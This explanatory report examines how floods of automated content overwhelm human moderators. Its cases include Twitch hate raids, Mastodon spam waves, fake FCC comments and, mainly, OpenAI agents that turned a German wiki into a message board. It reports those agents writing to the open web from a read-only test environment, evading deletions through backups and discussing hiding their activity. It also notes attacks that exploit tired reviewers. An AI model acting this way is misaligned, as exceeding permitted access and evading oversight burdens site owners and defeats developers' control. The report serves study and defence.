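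An attacker could exploit a tiring reviewer by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with C at 25, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions, and the success rate climbed towards 80% as the attacker added more. A guard that escalated only 26% of routine actions stopped the attack until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions, but by about 250 it did no better than the other guard.

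The only human judgements in the study are Turan's own 125 labels. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and says that a study of real reviewers would be needed to confirm the result. The formula also assumes that reviewers start out perfect, and it has no term for rest. A moderation team therefore cannot use the numbers in the table to work out how many items a person can handle, though the numbers show how adding reviews could backfire.

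### Loss of skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. Developers cannot test every possible sequence of actions in advance, so someone has to supervise agents while they work. The agents produce plans and actions faster than that person can follow, and the person begins to approve them out of habit. With less active involvement, the overseer loses track of the situation and gets out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

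Overwork could create a feedback loop, because developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which would be even easier to approve without thinking.

The claim about volume is the best supported, and the interviews with developers fit it, although Passi is an author of both papers. There is much less evidence that skills decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their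 centres introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in patient mix could explain some or all of the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which reports a later trial, also describes the evidence as scarce. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk, not something they have observed.

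Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects. This is a reason to expect slower adaptation, but only long-term studies could show whether people fail to adapt. Another objection is that better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that a tired person still has to read them. A third objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on human preferences only works if the preferences reflect careful judgement.

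The argument that skills fade when a machine takes over the practice fits some moderators better than others. Overloaded moderators get more practice at judging posts. Loss of skill is more plausible on a site where software handles nearly all the removals and people rarely see an ordinary case. Overload might still stop moderators from learning, for example if they no longer have time to discuss difficult cases with colleagues.

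### Two decades of blocks on Wikipedia

Wikipedia publishes nearly all administrator actions, so researchers can see how administrators' decisions have changed over a long period. Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and a longtime Wikipedia volunteer, analysed more than 20 million entries in the English edition's block log from 2004 to 2024. The resulting journal article, *The block log*, compared how often administrators blocked users, how long the blocks lasted, and what reasons administrators gave. Bayer and Bri (2026) reprint its abstract in *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*.

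McGrady's own account, Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia's Volunteers* (2026), reports that the number of administrators has fallen from almost 1,800 in 2011 to just over 800, some of whom are inactive. The number of contributors has held fairly steady at about 40,000 since 2010, so there are now about 50 contributors for each administrator instead of 22. The encyclopedia grew from one million articles in 2006 to seven million in May 2025.

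Most of the 20 million blocks were not decisions about individual people. Since 2020, administrators have used bots to block proxies, services that hide a user's identity, before anyone misuses them. One bot, ST47ProxyBot, has made more blocks than any other account in the site's history. This saves administrators a lot of work but sometimes shuts out honest contributors who use a proxy for privacy.

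After excluding proxy blocks, McGrady found that blocks had become longer on average and that administrators more often gave general reasons such as "disruption", which can cover almost any unhelpful behaviour. McGrady sees these changes as signs of a workforce trying to keep up. According to Techdirt, research on blocked users shows that people who find a sanction vague or unfair are more likely to leave or resist than to reform.

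Overload is only one possible explanation. Administrators often choose "disruption" partly because it is on a list of standard reasons. The offences have also changed. Vandalism led to most blocks in the early years but now accounts for about a quarter, while blocks for promotional editing and for using several accounts to manipulate content have increased. Administrators may well give longer blocks for a promotional campaign than for a schoolchild's joke, regardless of their workload.

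If workload did play a part, it made administrators stricter, whereas the patent examiners became more lenient. Perhaps busy reviewers choose whichever decision takes the least effort. Leaving an edit alone is easy, but once an account has caused trouble, a long block with a standard reason takes less time than several warnings and a second review.

Gilbert describes similar pressures on AskHistorians, where moderators remove every answer that is not thorough. The team used to judge only whether an answer showed expertise, and now also has to judge whether a person wrote it. Members increasingly accuse each other of using AI, and the moderators remove those accusations too. The accused are often real experts, including one famous historian, and people who are learning English or have disabilities are disproportionately suspected. Moderators have made the same mistake and wrongly banned people.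 This is one moderator's testimony, without counts of errors or review times, so it cannot show whether mistakes became more common as the workload grew.

### Accuracy during a flood

Wikipedia's log records what administrators decided, but not whether they were right. Few studies seem to have measured how moderators' accuracy changes during a real flood, and this is the main gap in the evidence. A study would need items whose correct outcome is already known. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known bad items into the review stream and counting how many of them reviewers catch. They also suggest having reviewers judge past items again with enough time, and comparing the results with decisions made under normal working pressure.

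On the railway wiki, a researcher could take 200 edits that the administrator handled during a quiet month and 200 from the flood, and ask experienced editors to check them all, not knowing which period each came from. This would reveal both missed errors and wrongful removals without planting false statements on pages that people read. Hidden test items would be safer in a prepublication queue, but each would still take some of the reviewer's time.

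### Leaving the role

Overload could also reduce capacity by driving moderators away. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (Asikin-Garmager, Liou et al., 2026), a Wikimedia Foundation study, examined administrator records from 284 language editions of Wikipedia. Half have gained active administrators since 2018, but 14 of the 21 editions with the most active administrators have lost some, and the English edition has lost the most.

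The number of administrators who leave each year has stayed fairly stable, but in 10 of the 14 shrinking editions too few new ones have joined to replace them. In a survey of current administrators in six languages, which received 805 responses, 87% said they rarely or never considered quitting the role. The survey leaves out everyone who had already quit, but the stable number of departures is consistent with its result.

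Some administrators leave because of the work. Former administrators cited burnout, conflict with other editors, and less free time. One from the French edition had felt for months that they were not doing enough and decided it would be irresponsible to stay. Of the current administrators surveyed, 96% had experienced conflict and 69% reported abuse or harassment.

A heavy workload may do more damage by discouraging potential replacements. The researchers also surveyed 2,244 editors who met the formal requirements to be administrators but did not hold the role. Among those with little interest in becoming administrators, 66% preferred to concentrate on editing, 55% thought the work would take too much time, and 35% worried about conflict. One former administrator also called the selection process "the worst week of my life". If a heavier workload deters candidates, each unfilled place leaves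 more work for the remaining administrators and could deter further candidates.

These records end in June 2025, so they mostly reflect gradual pressure. A sudden flood might drive people out faster. The study also counts anyone who takes at least one administrative action in a month as active, so an administrator who cut back from 500 actions a month to five would still count.

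## What did raids and spam waves by simple bots show?

Before AI agents became capable, automated floods came from simple bots that posted the same text, or slight variations on it, from accounts made in bulk. Three of these floods are well documented: the "hate raids" on the livestreaming site Twitch in 2021, a spam wave across the social network Mastodon in 2024, and millions of fake comments to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 2017. Moderators had seconds to react on Twitch and days on Mastodon, while the FCC had months.

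### Hate raids on Twitch

On Twitch, a streamer broadcasts live video while viewers type in a chat window beside it. "Raiding" was originally a friendly practice in which streamers who finish for the day send their viewers to someone else's channel. In a hate raid, many accounts, usually bots, fill the chat with abuse, in most cases without using the official raid feature. TechRadar's *When action leads to inaction* dates the first reports of the 2021 wave to May.

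Some attacks used follow alerts instead of chat messages. Many streamers show an animation and play a sound whenever someone follows their channel, so hundreds of bots following at once could disrupt a broadcast for minutes or hours. Some bots repeatedly followed and unfollowed a channel to keep setting off the alert.

*Hate Raids on Twitch* (Han, Seering and colleagues, 2023) measured the raids that reached the chat. The researchers recorded about 245 million messages between 2 and 16 September 2021 from 9,664 channels with an average audience of at least 100. Twitch users had compiled a list of 1.3 million suspected bots, and 516 of these had posted raid messages in the recorded chats. The researchers then searched for other accounts that had posted nearly identical text (at least 95% similar) and repeated the search until they found no more, which added 1,067 accounts. They counted bot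 messages as part of the same raid if each came within two minutes of the one before.

Researchers found 60 raids on 57 channels. The median raid involved 32 bots and 36 messages, and the largest involved 222 bots. Most lasted less than 16 seconds.

The researchers also interviewed seven streamers who were Black, LGBTQ+ or both, and two developers of moderation tools. The streamers described much worse attacks. One was raided for about three and a half hours of a four-and-a-half-hour broadcast. Another spent whole nights running a tool that blocked 300,000 to 400,000 suspected bots at a time. Attackers published streamers' home addresses, and one streamer went to the police and a lawyer after threats against their children.

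No raid in the chat data lasted that long. The researchers excluded small channels to protect their privacy, but nearly 99% of Twitch streams averaged fewer than 50 viewers, so the 16-second raid may be typical only of larger channels.

### Why bans fell behind

One person taking four seconds per ban, about the pace of the quickest Reddit moderators, could ban four of the 32 accounts before a 16-second raid ended. Banning all 32 would take about two minutes. Eight moderators banning different accounts at that pace would finish just as the raid ended.

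By then the bans would achieve little, because moderators were mostly banning accounts the attackers had already finished with. About four in five bots sent only one message in a raid, and almost two-thirds appeared in only one of the recorded channels.

In longer attacks, bans failed because new accounts were easy to make. Cai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), whose paper is also called *Hate Raids on Twitch*, studied how people on r/Twitch, the main Reddit forum about the site, discussed the raids. They collected 182 threads, discarded the irrelevant ones, and sorted the remaining 55 threads and 3,944 comments by theme. About 94% of the posts date from after 28 August 2021, when the forum's moderators published an announcement about the raids. The study is a good source on what people tried and disliked at the height of the crisis, but not on how common their experiences were.

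Streamers in these threads shared a list of more than 1,800 bots named after a real user, "hoss". The bots came back under names such as "hoss00312_back". According to one streamer, a single verified email address was enough to create thousands of accounts. Blocking network addresses did not help much, since attackers could switch to new ones and an innocent person might later receive the old one. When a tool banned bots automatically, each ban posted a notice in the chat, so the notices could bury the conversation even when the bans worked.

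Some attackers used Twitch's own moderation against streamers by posting forbidden links or images in a channel and then reporting the streamer for showing them. Twitch banned one streamer twice, each time about an hour after the streamer had deleted such links. The streamer's first appeal was still unanswered when they wrote about the bans.

### Whom the raiders chose

The chat data only partly support news reports that the raids were attacks on Black and LGBTQ+ streamers, though six of the seven streamers whom Han and colleagues interviewed agreed with that description. Anti-Black racism appeared in 59 of the 60 raids, but only about a tenth of the raided streamers were Black. The same stock messages appeared in many channels regardless of who was broadcasting. The researchers also classified streamers' apparent race from their video and found no significant difference between the raided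 channels and a random sample.

Raided channels differed from the others in the identity tags that streamers use to help viewers find them. An LGBTQIA+ tag appeared on 13.5% of raided channels and 2.4% of the others, and a Black or African American tag on 9.6% and 0.2%, respectively. Each tag appeared on fewer than ten raided channels, but both differences were statistically significant. Scripts can also search for tags, so attackers may have used them to find targets automatically.

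### Defences and their cost to viewers

Volunteers had tools ready within days of the raids gaining wide attention. On 14 August a developer known as Sery asked Twitch users for examples of raid messages, and within about two weeks had built Sery_Bot, which checked accounts posting in chat against shared ban lists. Later versions also checked their age and scanned their profile pictures for swastikas. More than 55,000 channels added the bot within two months.

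Only about a third of the 1,583 raiding bots in the study were on the ban list that the researchers started from. This may understate the value of ban lists, because a channel that had already banned the listed accounts would not have received their messages.

Other volunteers built "panic buttons" that changed several settings at once. A typical one cleared the chat, turned off follower alerts and let only paying subscribers post. Twitch released an official equivalent, Shield Mode, in late November 2022, more than a year after the first volunteer versions.

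A panic button spares the streamer from judging individual accounts, but it also silences honest viewers. One streamer's version restricted the chat for ten minutes, about 40 times as long as a typical raid in the chat data. That may still be reasonable, since a streamer cannot know whether an attack will last 16 seconds or three hours. Users in the Reddit threads strongly preferred panic buttons to permanent restrictions because the chat could return to normal afterwards.

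Permanent restrictions hurt small channels the most. One viewer said they leave any channel where only followers can post. Bots could get around that rule by following a channel while it was offline. One streamer said almost everyone refused to require a verified email address for fear of losing potential chatters. Twitch's word filter, AutoMod, which researchers later audited, let misspelt slurs through and sometimes treated ordinary LGBTQ terms as sexual content. It could therefore disrupt the communities that needed protection.

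Neither study measured how many raids these defences stopped. One streamer interviewed said the volunteer tools had helped "immensely". Twitch disabled the raiding accounts quickly, and when Han and colleagues looked them up later, they could retrieve details for only 33. But volunteer tools, phone verification and legal action all came within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. One streamer wondered whether the raids had declined or people had just grown tired of reporting them.

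### The September boycott

On 9 August 2021 a streamer called RekItRaven started the hashtag #TwitchDoBetter, and two days later Twitch publicly acknowledged the problem. RekItRaven and two others then organised #ADayOffTwitch, a one-day boycott on 1 September. TechRadar quotes an estimate by the journalist Zach Bussey that the boycott reduced activity on the site by 5% to 15%. The estimate is imprecise because other events also affected the numbers, including the start of the school year and two popular streamers leaving for YouTube.

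Participants disagreed about what the boycott achieved. One organiser thought it had raised awareness, as they had hoped. Another streamer complained that it had no concrete demands and amounted to "a bunch of people just not logging in". Cai and colleagues found that some small streamers who worked that day gained viewers because they had less competition, while others lost followers or faced harassment for not joining the boycott.

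On 9 September Twitch sued two people, identified only by their usernames, whom it accused of running the bots. It said in the lawsuit that it had introduced stricter identity controls, machine learning to detect bots, and a longer list of banned words. The boycott may have added pressure, but RekItRaven had already tweeted on 26 August that Twitch was working on new tools.

### Unattended servers on Mastodon

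Mastodon is part of the fediverse, a network of independently run servers that exchange posts. Administrators can delete accounts only on their own server, so to stop spam from elsewhere they have to mute or block the sender or the sender's whole server. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025) argues that checking by hand is infeasible in such a network because posts spread easily between servers with different rules and volunteer administrators are few.

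The spam wave of February 2024 reportedly began as a quarrel between teenagers on two Japanese-language Discord servers. They used a bot that created accounts on any Mastodon server with open registration and spammed users across the network. TechCrunch reported that Mastodon's founder, Eugen Rochko, told users this attack was harder to moderate than earlier ones because the attackers deliberately went through smaller servers. Many of these servers had nobody watching them, according to Sunny Garden (2024), a Mastodon server with about 500 active users.

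The spam reached people very unevenly. *Spammy Saturday* (Smith, 2024) cites a poll of roughly a thousand users in which only 6% had received any, but those who did tended to get a lot. Sunny Garden handled 57 reports that month, probably a record, and a few accounts had received all of the spam. Some administrators also faced hundreds or thousands of dollars in extra server costs.

Administrators responded by dealing with whole servers instead of single accounts. One of them, Erik Uden, spent nine hours checking reports by hand and then published *To all Fedi Admins currently being hit with a spam wave*, with a list of 63 servers to mute. Anyone who imported the list could make one decision instead of many. Muting a server also hid its real users' posts along with the spam. Uden therefore asked others to mute servers before blocking them and to reverse the decision later, since some of the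 servers' administrators "may have just been asleep".

All the spam accounts on Uden's server had used the same disposable email provider. Another server, hessen.social, escaped the attack because it had blocked that provider long before. The spammers also connected through Tor, a network that hides users' locations. Uden opposed blocking sign-ups from Tor because political refugees and whistleblowers rely on it.

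The spam suddenly stopped on 17 February. Uden reported that it then returned with new text and images that got past the filters. Uden kept updating the list for weeks, and a later version still named 47 servers.

Mastodon responded with an update that closed registration by default. If a server had open registration but no moderator had been active for a week, new accounts would need approval. Fediverse Report's *Last Week in Fediverse* pointed out that neglected servers were the least likely to install the update. However, many of them ran on commercial hosting services that install updates automatically, so the change probably reached some of them anyway.

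Spammers apparently reused the same script in October 2024, and volunteers tried a different response. IFTAS's *Coordinated Community Response Mitigates Fediverse Spam Attack* (2024) describes how they contacted the operators of the fewer than 100 servers sending spam, instead of trying to warn up to 30,000 servers that might receive it. After 24 hours, only ten were still sending spam. Complaints to hosting companies reduced this to six apparently abandoned servers, and almost all the spam had stopped within 48 hours.

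IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, thinks Mastodon's update probably helped too. Most of the October spam came from servers running Misskey, a different program that the update did not affect. This could be because Mastodon had become harder to exploit, or because Misskey is popular in Japan, where the attackers seem to have lived.

### Fake comments to the FCC

In 2017 the FCC asked for public comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. US agencies must consider such comments. The FCC received more than 22 million, and reading them at one minute each would have taken about 180 people a full working year.

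New York's attorney general concluded in May 2021 that 18 million of the comments sent to the FCC on net neutrality were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). About 8.5 million came from a campaign funded by the broadband industry, and another 7.7 million apparently came from one college student in California, as The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reported. Three companies that generated comments for the industry campaign agreed to pay $4.4 million. The attorney general found no direct evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

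BuzzFeed News had published similar findings in 2019, but that was still two years after the repeal. By then, removing the fake comments could not change the decision, and nobody can say how much they had influenced it. A long review period helps little unless someone uses it to check whether the people named on the comments wrote them.

### What AI-written text changes

Text written by a language model most weakens defences that depend on finding repeated messages. Han and colleagues found two-thirds of the raiding bots by matching their messages to those of known bots. If every message had been different, this method would have found only the 516 accounts already on the list. In 2021, Farrell and Schneier wrote in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators detected the fake comments to the FCC because they were relatively crude, and that AI could produce convincing ones in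 large numbers. Investigators could still ask the supposed authors whether they wrote the comments, but that takes far longer than searching for copied text.

Sudden bursts remain easy to notice whatever the messages say. If 32 unfamiliar accounts start talking within 16 seconds, a streamer can press a panic button without reading the messages. Attackers who want to upset someone live on camera will probably keep using bursts because they disrupt the stream. An agent trying to make lasting edits to a wiki doesn't need that disruption and could spread its edits over weeks.

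Limits on creating accounts should hold up better than text filters, because AI-written text does not make email addresses or phone numbers cheaper. But Mastodon servers still faced new floods of sign-ups in 2026. Manual approval is also more vulnerable than it was in 2024, because an agent can choose a believable name and write a believable reason for joining. Nearly all the Twitch bots had usernames made of random letters and numbers, which a moderator could reject at a glance.

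Volunteers could build tools before the platforms did partly because each attack stayed the same for a while. On Twitch, one channel's attackers changed their message after 27 minutes, and on Mastodon the spammers came back with new material after a pause. An agent could change its approach each time it was blocked. Volunteers can also use AI to write their tools faster, but they still have to notice the change and get an update to thousands of channels or servers.

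Raids by people may be a better guide to raids by agents than raids by simple bots are. In March 2022, users of another streaming site attacked women and LGBTQ+ streamers on Twitch by hand, and Han and colleagues think defences against bots would probably not have stopped them. The attackers who got streamers banned also had to play different roles and respond to what their target did. Such attacks used to need a group of people with time to spare, but one operator with several agents might now be able to attack many channels at once.

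## What happened when AI agents reached sites run by people?

In the best-documented case of AI agents flooding a site, thousands of agents turned a little-used wiki into a message board for sharing answers. OpenAI was running them on timed web research tasks in May 2026, and nobody seems to have sent them there deliberately. AI agents, or accounts that behaved like them, also reached Wikipedia, several Mastodon servers, people's email inboxes and the relaunched link-sharing site Digg, but those cases are much less well documented.

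### DseWiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for software developers that let anyone edit it for 25 years. Cornelißen's (2026) *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* reports that it runs on a server in Graz, Austria, owned by Helmut Leitner, who hosts several wikis. One person moderated its 2,640 pages, and ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports only about 20 edits in the previous decade.

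Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, pieced together what happened in their report *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, takes these dates from it:

- 11 May: agents made test edits on the practice page of another wiki.
- 24 May: they started posting collections of links on DseWiki.
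- 2 June: the moderator noticed the spam and cleaned it up.
- 16 June: activity jumped, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week.
- 19 June: agents noticed that someone was deleting their pages, and adapted.
- 22 June: the edits stopped.
- 1–2 July: agents made a last burst of edits on a different topic.

In the peak week, DseWiki received about 1,900 edits a day, more than one a minute. It received as many edits every 16 minutes as it had in the previous ten years.

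The agents had to look up figures such as US wages or education statistics, and in some rounds they had as little as 13 seconds to answer. Later groups of agents got the same questions as earlier ones, so a note from an earlier agent could contain the answer a later one needed. OpenAI had intended the test environment to let agents only read the internet, not write to it, but the agents found that some old wikis accepted their edits.

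The flood had nothing to do with German software developers or the wiki's pages, so DseWiki's moderator had no clue why it had come, whereas a Twitch streamer could at least guess the reason for a hate raid. The spam was easy to recognise, because notes in English about construction wages in the United States do not belong on a German programming wiki, and the moderator could delete them without checking their references. The only difficulty was therefore the volume. Plausible articles about programming, in German, would have taken the moderator far longer to judge.

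### Counting the edits

Published totals of the agents' posts or edits range from about 13,000 to 18,000, mostly because they count different things. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, which broke the story for Reuters on 4 September, reported more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki. The researchers' total of about 18,000 posts covers six wikis. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* attributes roughly 17,000 of these to DseWiki. ICTbusiness attributes all 18,000 to DseWiki, which looks like a mistake.

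The researchers also published their dataset, which according to Cornelißen contains 14,666 edits, 13,403 of them on DseWiki. This is the safest count because anyone can check it, though it may well be too low. By any of these counts, the great majority of the edits came in the week after 16 June.

### One moderator and 400 pages a day

Business Today (2026) reports that one moderator was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. Some accounts describe this as about 400 new entries a day, which is roughly right for pages but much too low for edits. Business Today applies its rates to the five days after 19 June, but that period cannot be quite right because the edits stopped on 22 June.

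The figure of 400 is probably conservative. Cornelißen counts about 4,584 pages created by agents, 1.7 times as many as the wiki itself contains. The dataset has 14,666 edits, or about three per page. If that ratio held in the peak week, 1,900 edits a day would have produced around 600 new pages daily.

The number of pages is a better measure of the moderator's work than the number of edits, because deleting a page also removes every edit to it. But edits to existing pages had to be handled separately. For example, agents replaced the front page with lists of links nine times, and someone had to restore it each time.

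The wiki normally needed almost no attention, but it was now gaining 400 pages a day while the moderator deleted 100, so the backlog grew by 300 pages a day. The moderator worked through it by hand every evening for six weeks, spending tens of hours in total. If "tens" means 20 to 40 hours, and the moderator deleted nearly all of the 4,584 pages, each page took between 16 and 31 seconds. At that rate, keeping up with 400 new pages would have taken roughly two to three and a half hours every day, without a break.

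The moderator never caught up while the agents were active, and the clean-up lasted another five weeks after the main flood of pages ended. If the agents had continued at the same rate for those five weeks, they would have added about 10,500 pages, which would have taken another three and a half months of evenings to clear.

Deleting pages also had less effect than it would have had on a simple bot. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that agents tried to keep their message board going after the deletions began, and that one told the others where to find a backup. The deletions therefore led to some new pages that the moderator had to delete. No source gives the number of backups, so the size of this effect is unclear.

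Removing the pages in bulk might have saved the moderator most of the work. About 98.5% of the agents' edits on DseWiki came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and ordinary readers rarely edit a wiki from a data centre. Temporarily blocking Azure's addresses could have replaced thousands of decisions with one. The agents might have found a way around the block, since some of their messages discussed hiding their activity. The moderator would also have needed software that allowed such a block, and time to stop deleting pages and look for the pattern.

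### Who worked out the cause

The moderator noticed the spam nine days after it began, but about three months passed before anyone outside OpenAI worked out that AI agents had written it. Von Arx and Slade Byrd found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by agents. They recognised the edits as the work of agents from their speed, their focus on technical questions and the usernames, about half of which suggested a link to OpenAI. Most of this evidence had been on public pages since June, but a moderator who sees spam has little reason to investigate its source.

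It is less clear when OpenAI found out. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said that company officials had known for weeks before the story appeared, and the researchers suspect that some employees knew earlier. According to Nolan, the activity stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the wiki, and the researchers inferred that the company had shut the agents down. Seetharaman and Satter, however, describe repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode. If those are the same visits, they cannot explain why the activity stopped, and the tests may simply have finished. The burst of edits on 1 July also suggests that OpenAI had not fully fixed the problem in June, because some agents could evidently still write to wikis.

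OpenAI first told Reuters that it could not respond to a report it had not seen, and denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. On 5 September, the day after the story appeared, it acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as message boards. It called this misalignment, meaning an AI system did something its developers had not intended. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its disclosure practices "need to expand". OpenAI did not say what it had known or when, but promised to publish a framework for reporting such incidents.

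The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but did not say when. The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days in the most severe cases. Nolan found no equivalent duty in US law. Because these reports go to a regulator, even a prompt one would help a moderator only if someone passed the warning on to the affected site. In June, a short message telling DseWiki whose agents these were and which addresses they used would have helped more than weeks of deleting.

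Leitner ended open editing on 4 September. According to a notice on the front page, the reason was heavy activity by AI agents, and people who want to edit must now ask Leitner for a password. This should keep agents out, and the wiki loses few contributors because it was recently getting only two edits a year. A wiki that still depended on newcomers would lose many more by doing the same.

### Traces on other websites

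*OpenAIs Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that within a week, researchers had linked the same group of agents to more than 20 other websites. These included link shorteners at several universities, public services for sharing text, and RubyGems, a directory of software packages for the Ruby programming language. Reuters reviewed findings from six researchers and groups, and described the behaviour on these sites as in some respects "closer to spam" than to hacking. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London regarded the agents' efforts to tamper with DseWiki as attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed.

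Some sites received few agent edits. Fortune (2026) describes a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher that had close to 30. Anyone could remove that many in a few minutes, but the teacher would first have to notice them and realise that they were not a student's experiments. When there are so few edits, detecting them is harder than removing them, and adding moderators' hours would do little unless someone regularly looked at the site.

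Outsiders did most of the searching for sites the agents had reached. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding new sites after the first report. Their count depends partly on where they looked, and it could keep rising for a long time. Slade Byrd told Fortune that the new finds pointed to activity before and after the period in the original report. OpenAI is much better placed to count the sites because the agents' traffic passed through its systems, but it had not given a number by 10 September.

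### Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, searched its records after these reports and published its findings on 5 October 2026 (summarised by Greig, 2026, in *Wikimedia Foundation*). It found edits to Wikipedia pages by OpenAI agents that had not gone through the community's approval process for bots. The edits were not published. Some were "potentially malicious" attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites.

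Agents also tried and failed to misuse a note-taking tool that the foundation runs for its volunteers. Other agents, which the foundation thinks OpenAI probably operated, wrote notes there about their tasks. Unlike on DseWiki, this note-writing "did not appear to turn into coordination", and the foundation found no evidence that agents had stolen information.

The agents put the heaviest load on the servers. Agents operated by OpenAI made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries. The foundation says this traffic potentially contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May, but does not claim that the agents caused it. Other traffic alone could have caused the outage.

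Most of the automated traffic to Wikipedia consisted of requests to read pages, which gave administrators no extra edits to check but used up money and engineers' time. The Wikimedia Foundation says its employees increasingly have to clean up after AI agents and that bots have greatly increased its use of bandwidth. On a small forum, one person may moderate posts, pay for the server and repair it. Agents that overload the server leave that person less time to moderate, even if they never post anything.

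The foundation was also concerned about how much effort the investigation took. It has security staff and detailed logs, yet it began looking for these agents only after outsiders had found them elsewhere, months after the May outage. Many smaller sites could not carry out such an investigation. "That burden is falling onto everyone else, including smaller organizations," the foundation wrote. It asked AI companies, at a minimum, to make their agents easy for website owners to identify. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's requests for comment.

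Labelling agents would help most with those whose operators mean no harm. If every agent edit on DseWiki had carried a reliable label, the moderator could have removed them all with one rule. A spammer would have no reason to use the label, so sites would still need other defences.

### Applications to join Mastodon servers

Kyle Kingsbury, who helps run a Mastodon server for a niche community, wrote in July 2025 that language models were undermining the manual approval of new accounts. Willison quotes the post, *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess*.

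Kingsbury strongly suspected that a market research company or its subcontractor was running an automated campaign. In this account, a language model evaluated a Mastodon server, wrote a plausible application to join it and then posted links to the company's reports. Kingsbury inferred this from the applications and posts, so the operator and exact method are uncertain. A person could have prepared the applications with AI help.

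The harm Kingsbury describes comes as much from uncertainty about whether applicants are real as from volume. Rejecting a real applicant can cut someone off from a community they would struggle to find elsewhere, while accepting a fake one lets spam in. Kingsbury lacked the time and emotional energy to make these decisions regularly, and wrote, "I don't know how to run a community forum in this future."

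Attempted sign-ups at another Mastodon server, datasci.social, rose by more than 1,000% in August 2026, to over 11 times the earlier level. Without the starting number, we can't tell much about the administrators' workload. A rise from two attempts a week to 22 would be a nuisance, but a rise from 100 a day to 1,100 would overwhelm most volunteers. Some attempts may also fail automatically before a person sees them.

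Even a modest number of fake applications makes approval less reliable. Suppose a server normally gets five genuine applications a week, and 50 fake ones raise the total elevenfold. An administrator who judges nine in ten of each kind correctly will accept an average of 4.5 real people and five fake accounts a week, so more than half of the new members will be fake. Rejecting every doubtful application would reduce that share, but it would also turn away more real people.

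Administrators also reported registrations under the name "Boom Protocol". Nothing establishes that the same operator was behind these registrations, the rise at datasci.social and the campaign Kingsbury described. Mastodon servers are easy to find and use similar sign-up forms, so unrelated operators could arrive at the same approach. Operators who used the same language model might also produce applications in the same style. Administrators who assumed a common source could look for the wrong pattern.

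On toot.wales, a Mastodon server for people in Wales and Welsh speakers elsewhere, an agent appealed against its suspension. Earlier, on Wikipedia, an agent filed a conduct complaint against the editors who had blocked it and wrote a blog post about the experience, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. In both cases, removing the agent created more work for people. These are single incidents, and a volunteer can easily answer one appeal, but they show that agents do contest moderators' decisions.

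### Email from iLands

In September 2026, AI agents on a service called iLands sent so much email that they overloaded the recipients. Many agents had each sent a little, and the founder found that no central instruction had caused the overload.

The founder had an interest in ruling out a deliberate campaign, but the explanation is plausible because agents could produce this much email without coordinating. Suppose 2,000 agents each send one email a week to someone on the same list of 20 well-known people. Each person then gets an average of 100 emails a week. No agent has sent more than a polite person would, so an operator who inspected any single agent would find nothing wrong.

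A cap of, say, ten emails a week per agent would not have reduced this flood. Seeing the problem requires adding up the messages by recipient, and usually only the operator has the data to do that, because recipients see only their own inboxes. The agents on DseWiki read and answered each other's messages, but agents that never communicate can produce the same overload if they have similar instructions and choose the same targets.

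Email also has no moderator between the sender and the reader, so each recipient has to sort the messages. Twenty people could each spend an hour on this and may never find out that the others have the same problem.

### Digg

Digg, a site where users share links and vote on which ones others should see, relaunched with an open beta on 14 January 2026. It banned tens of thousands of accounts and closed in mid-March. Digg blamed automated accounts, but also said it had struggled to draw people away from the platforms they already used.

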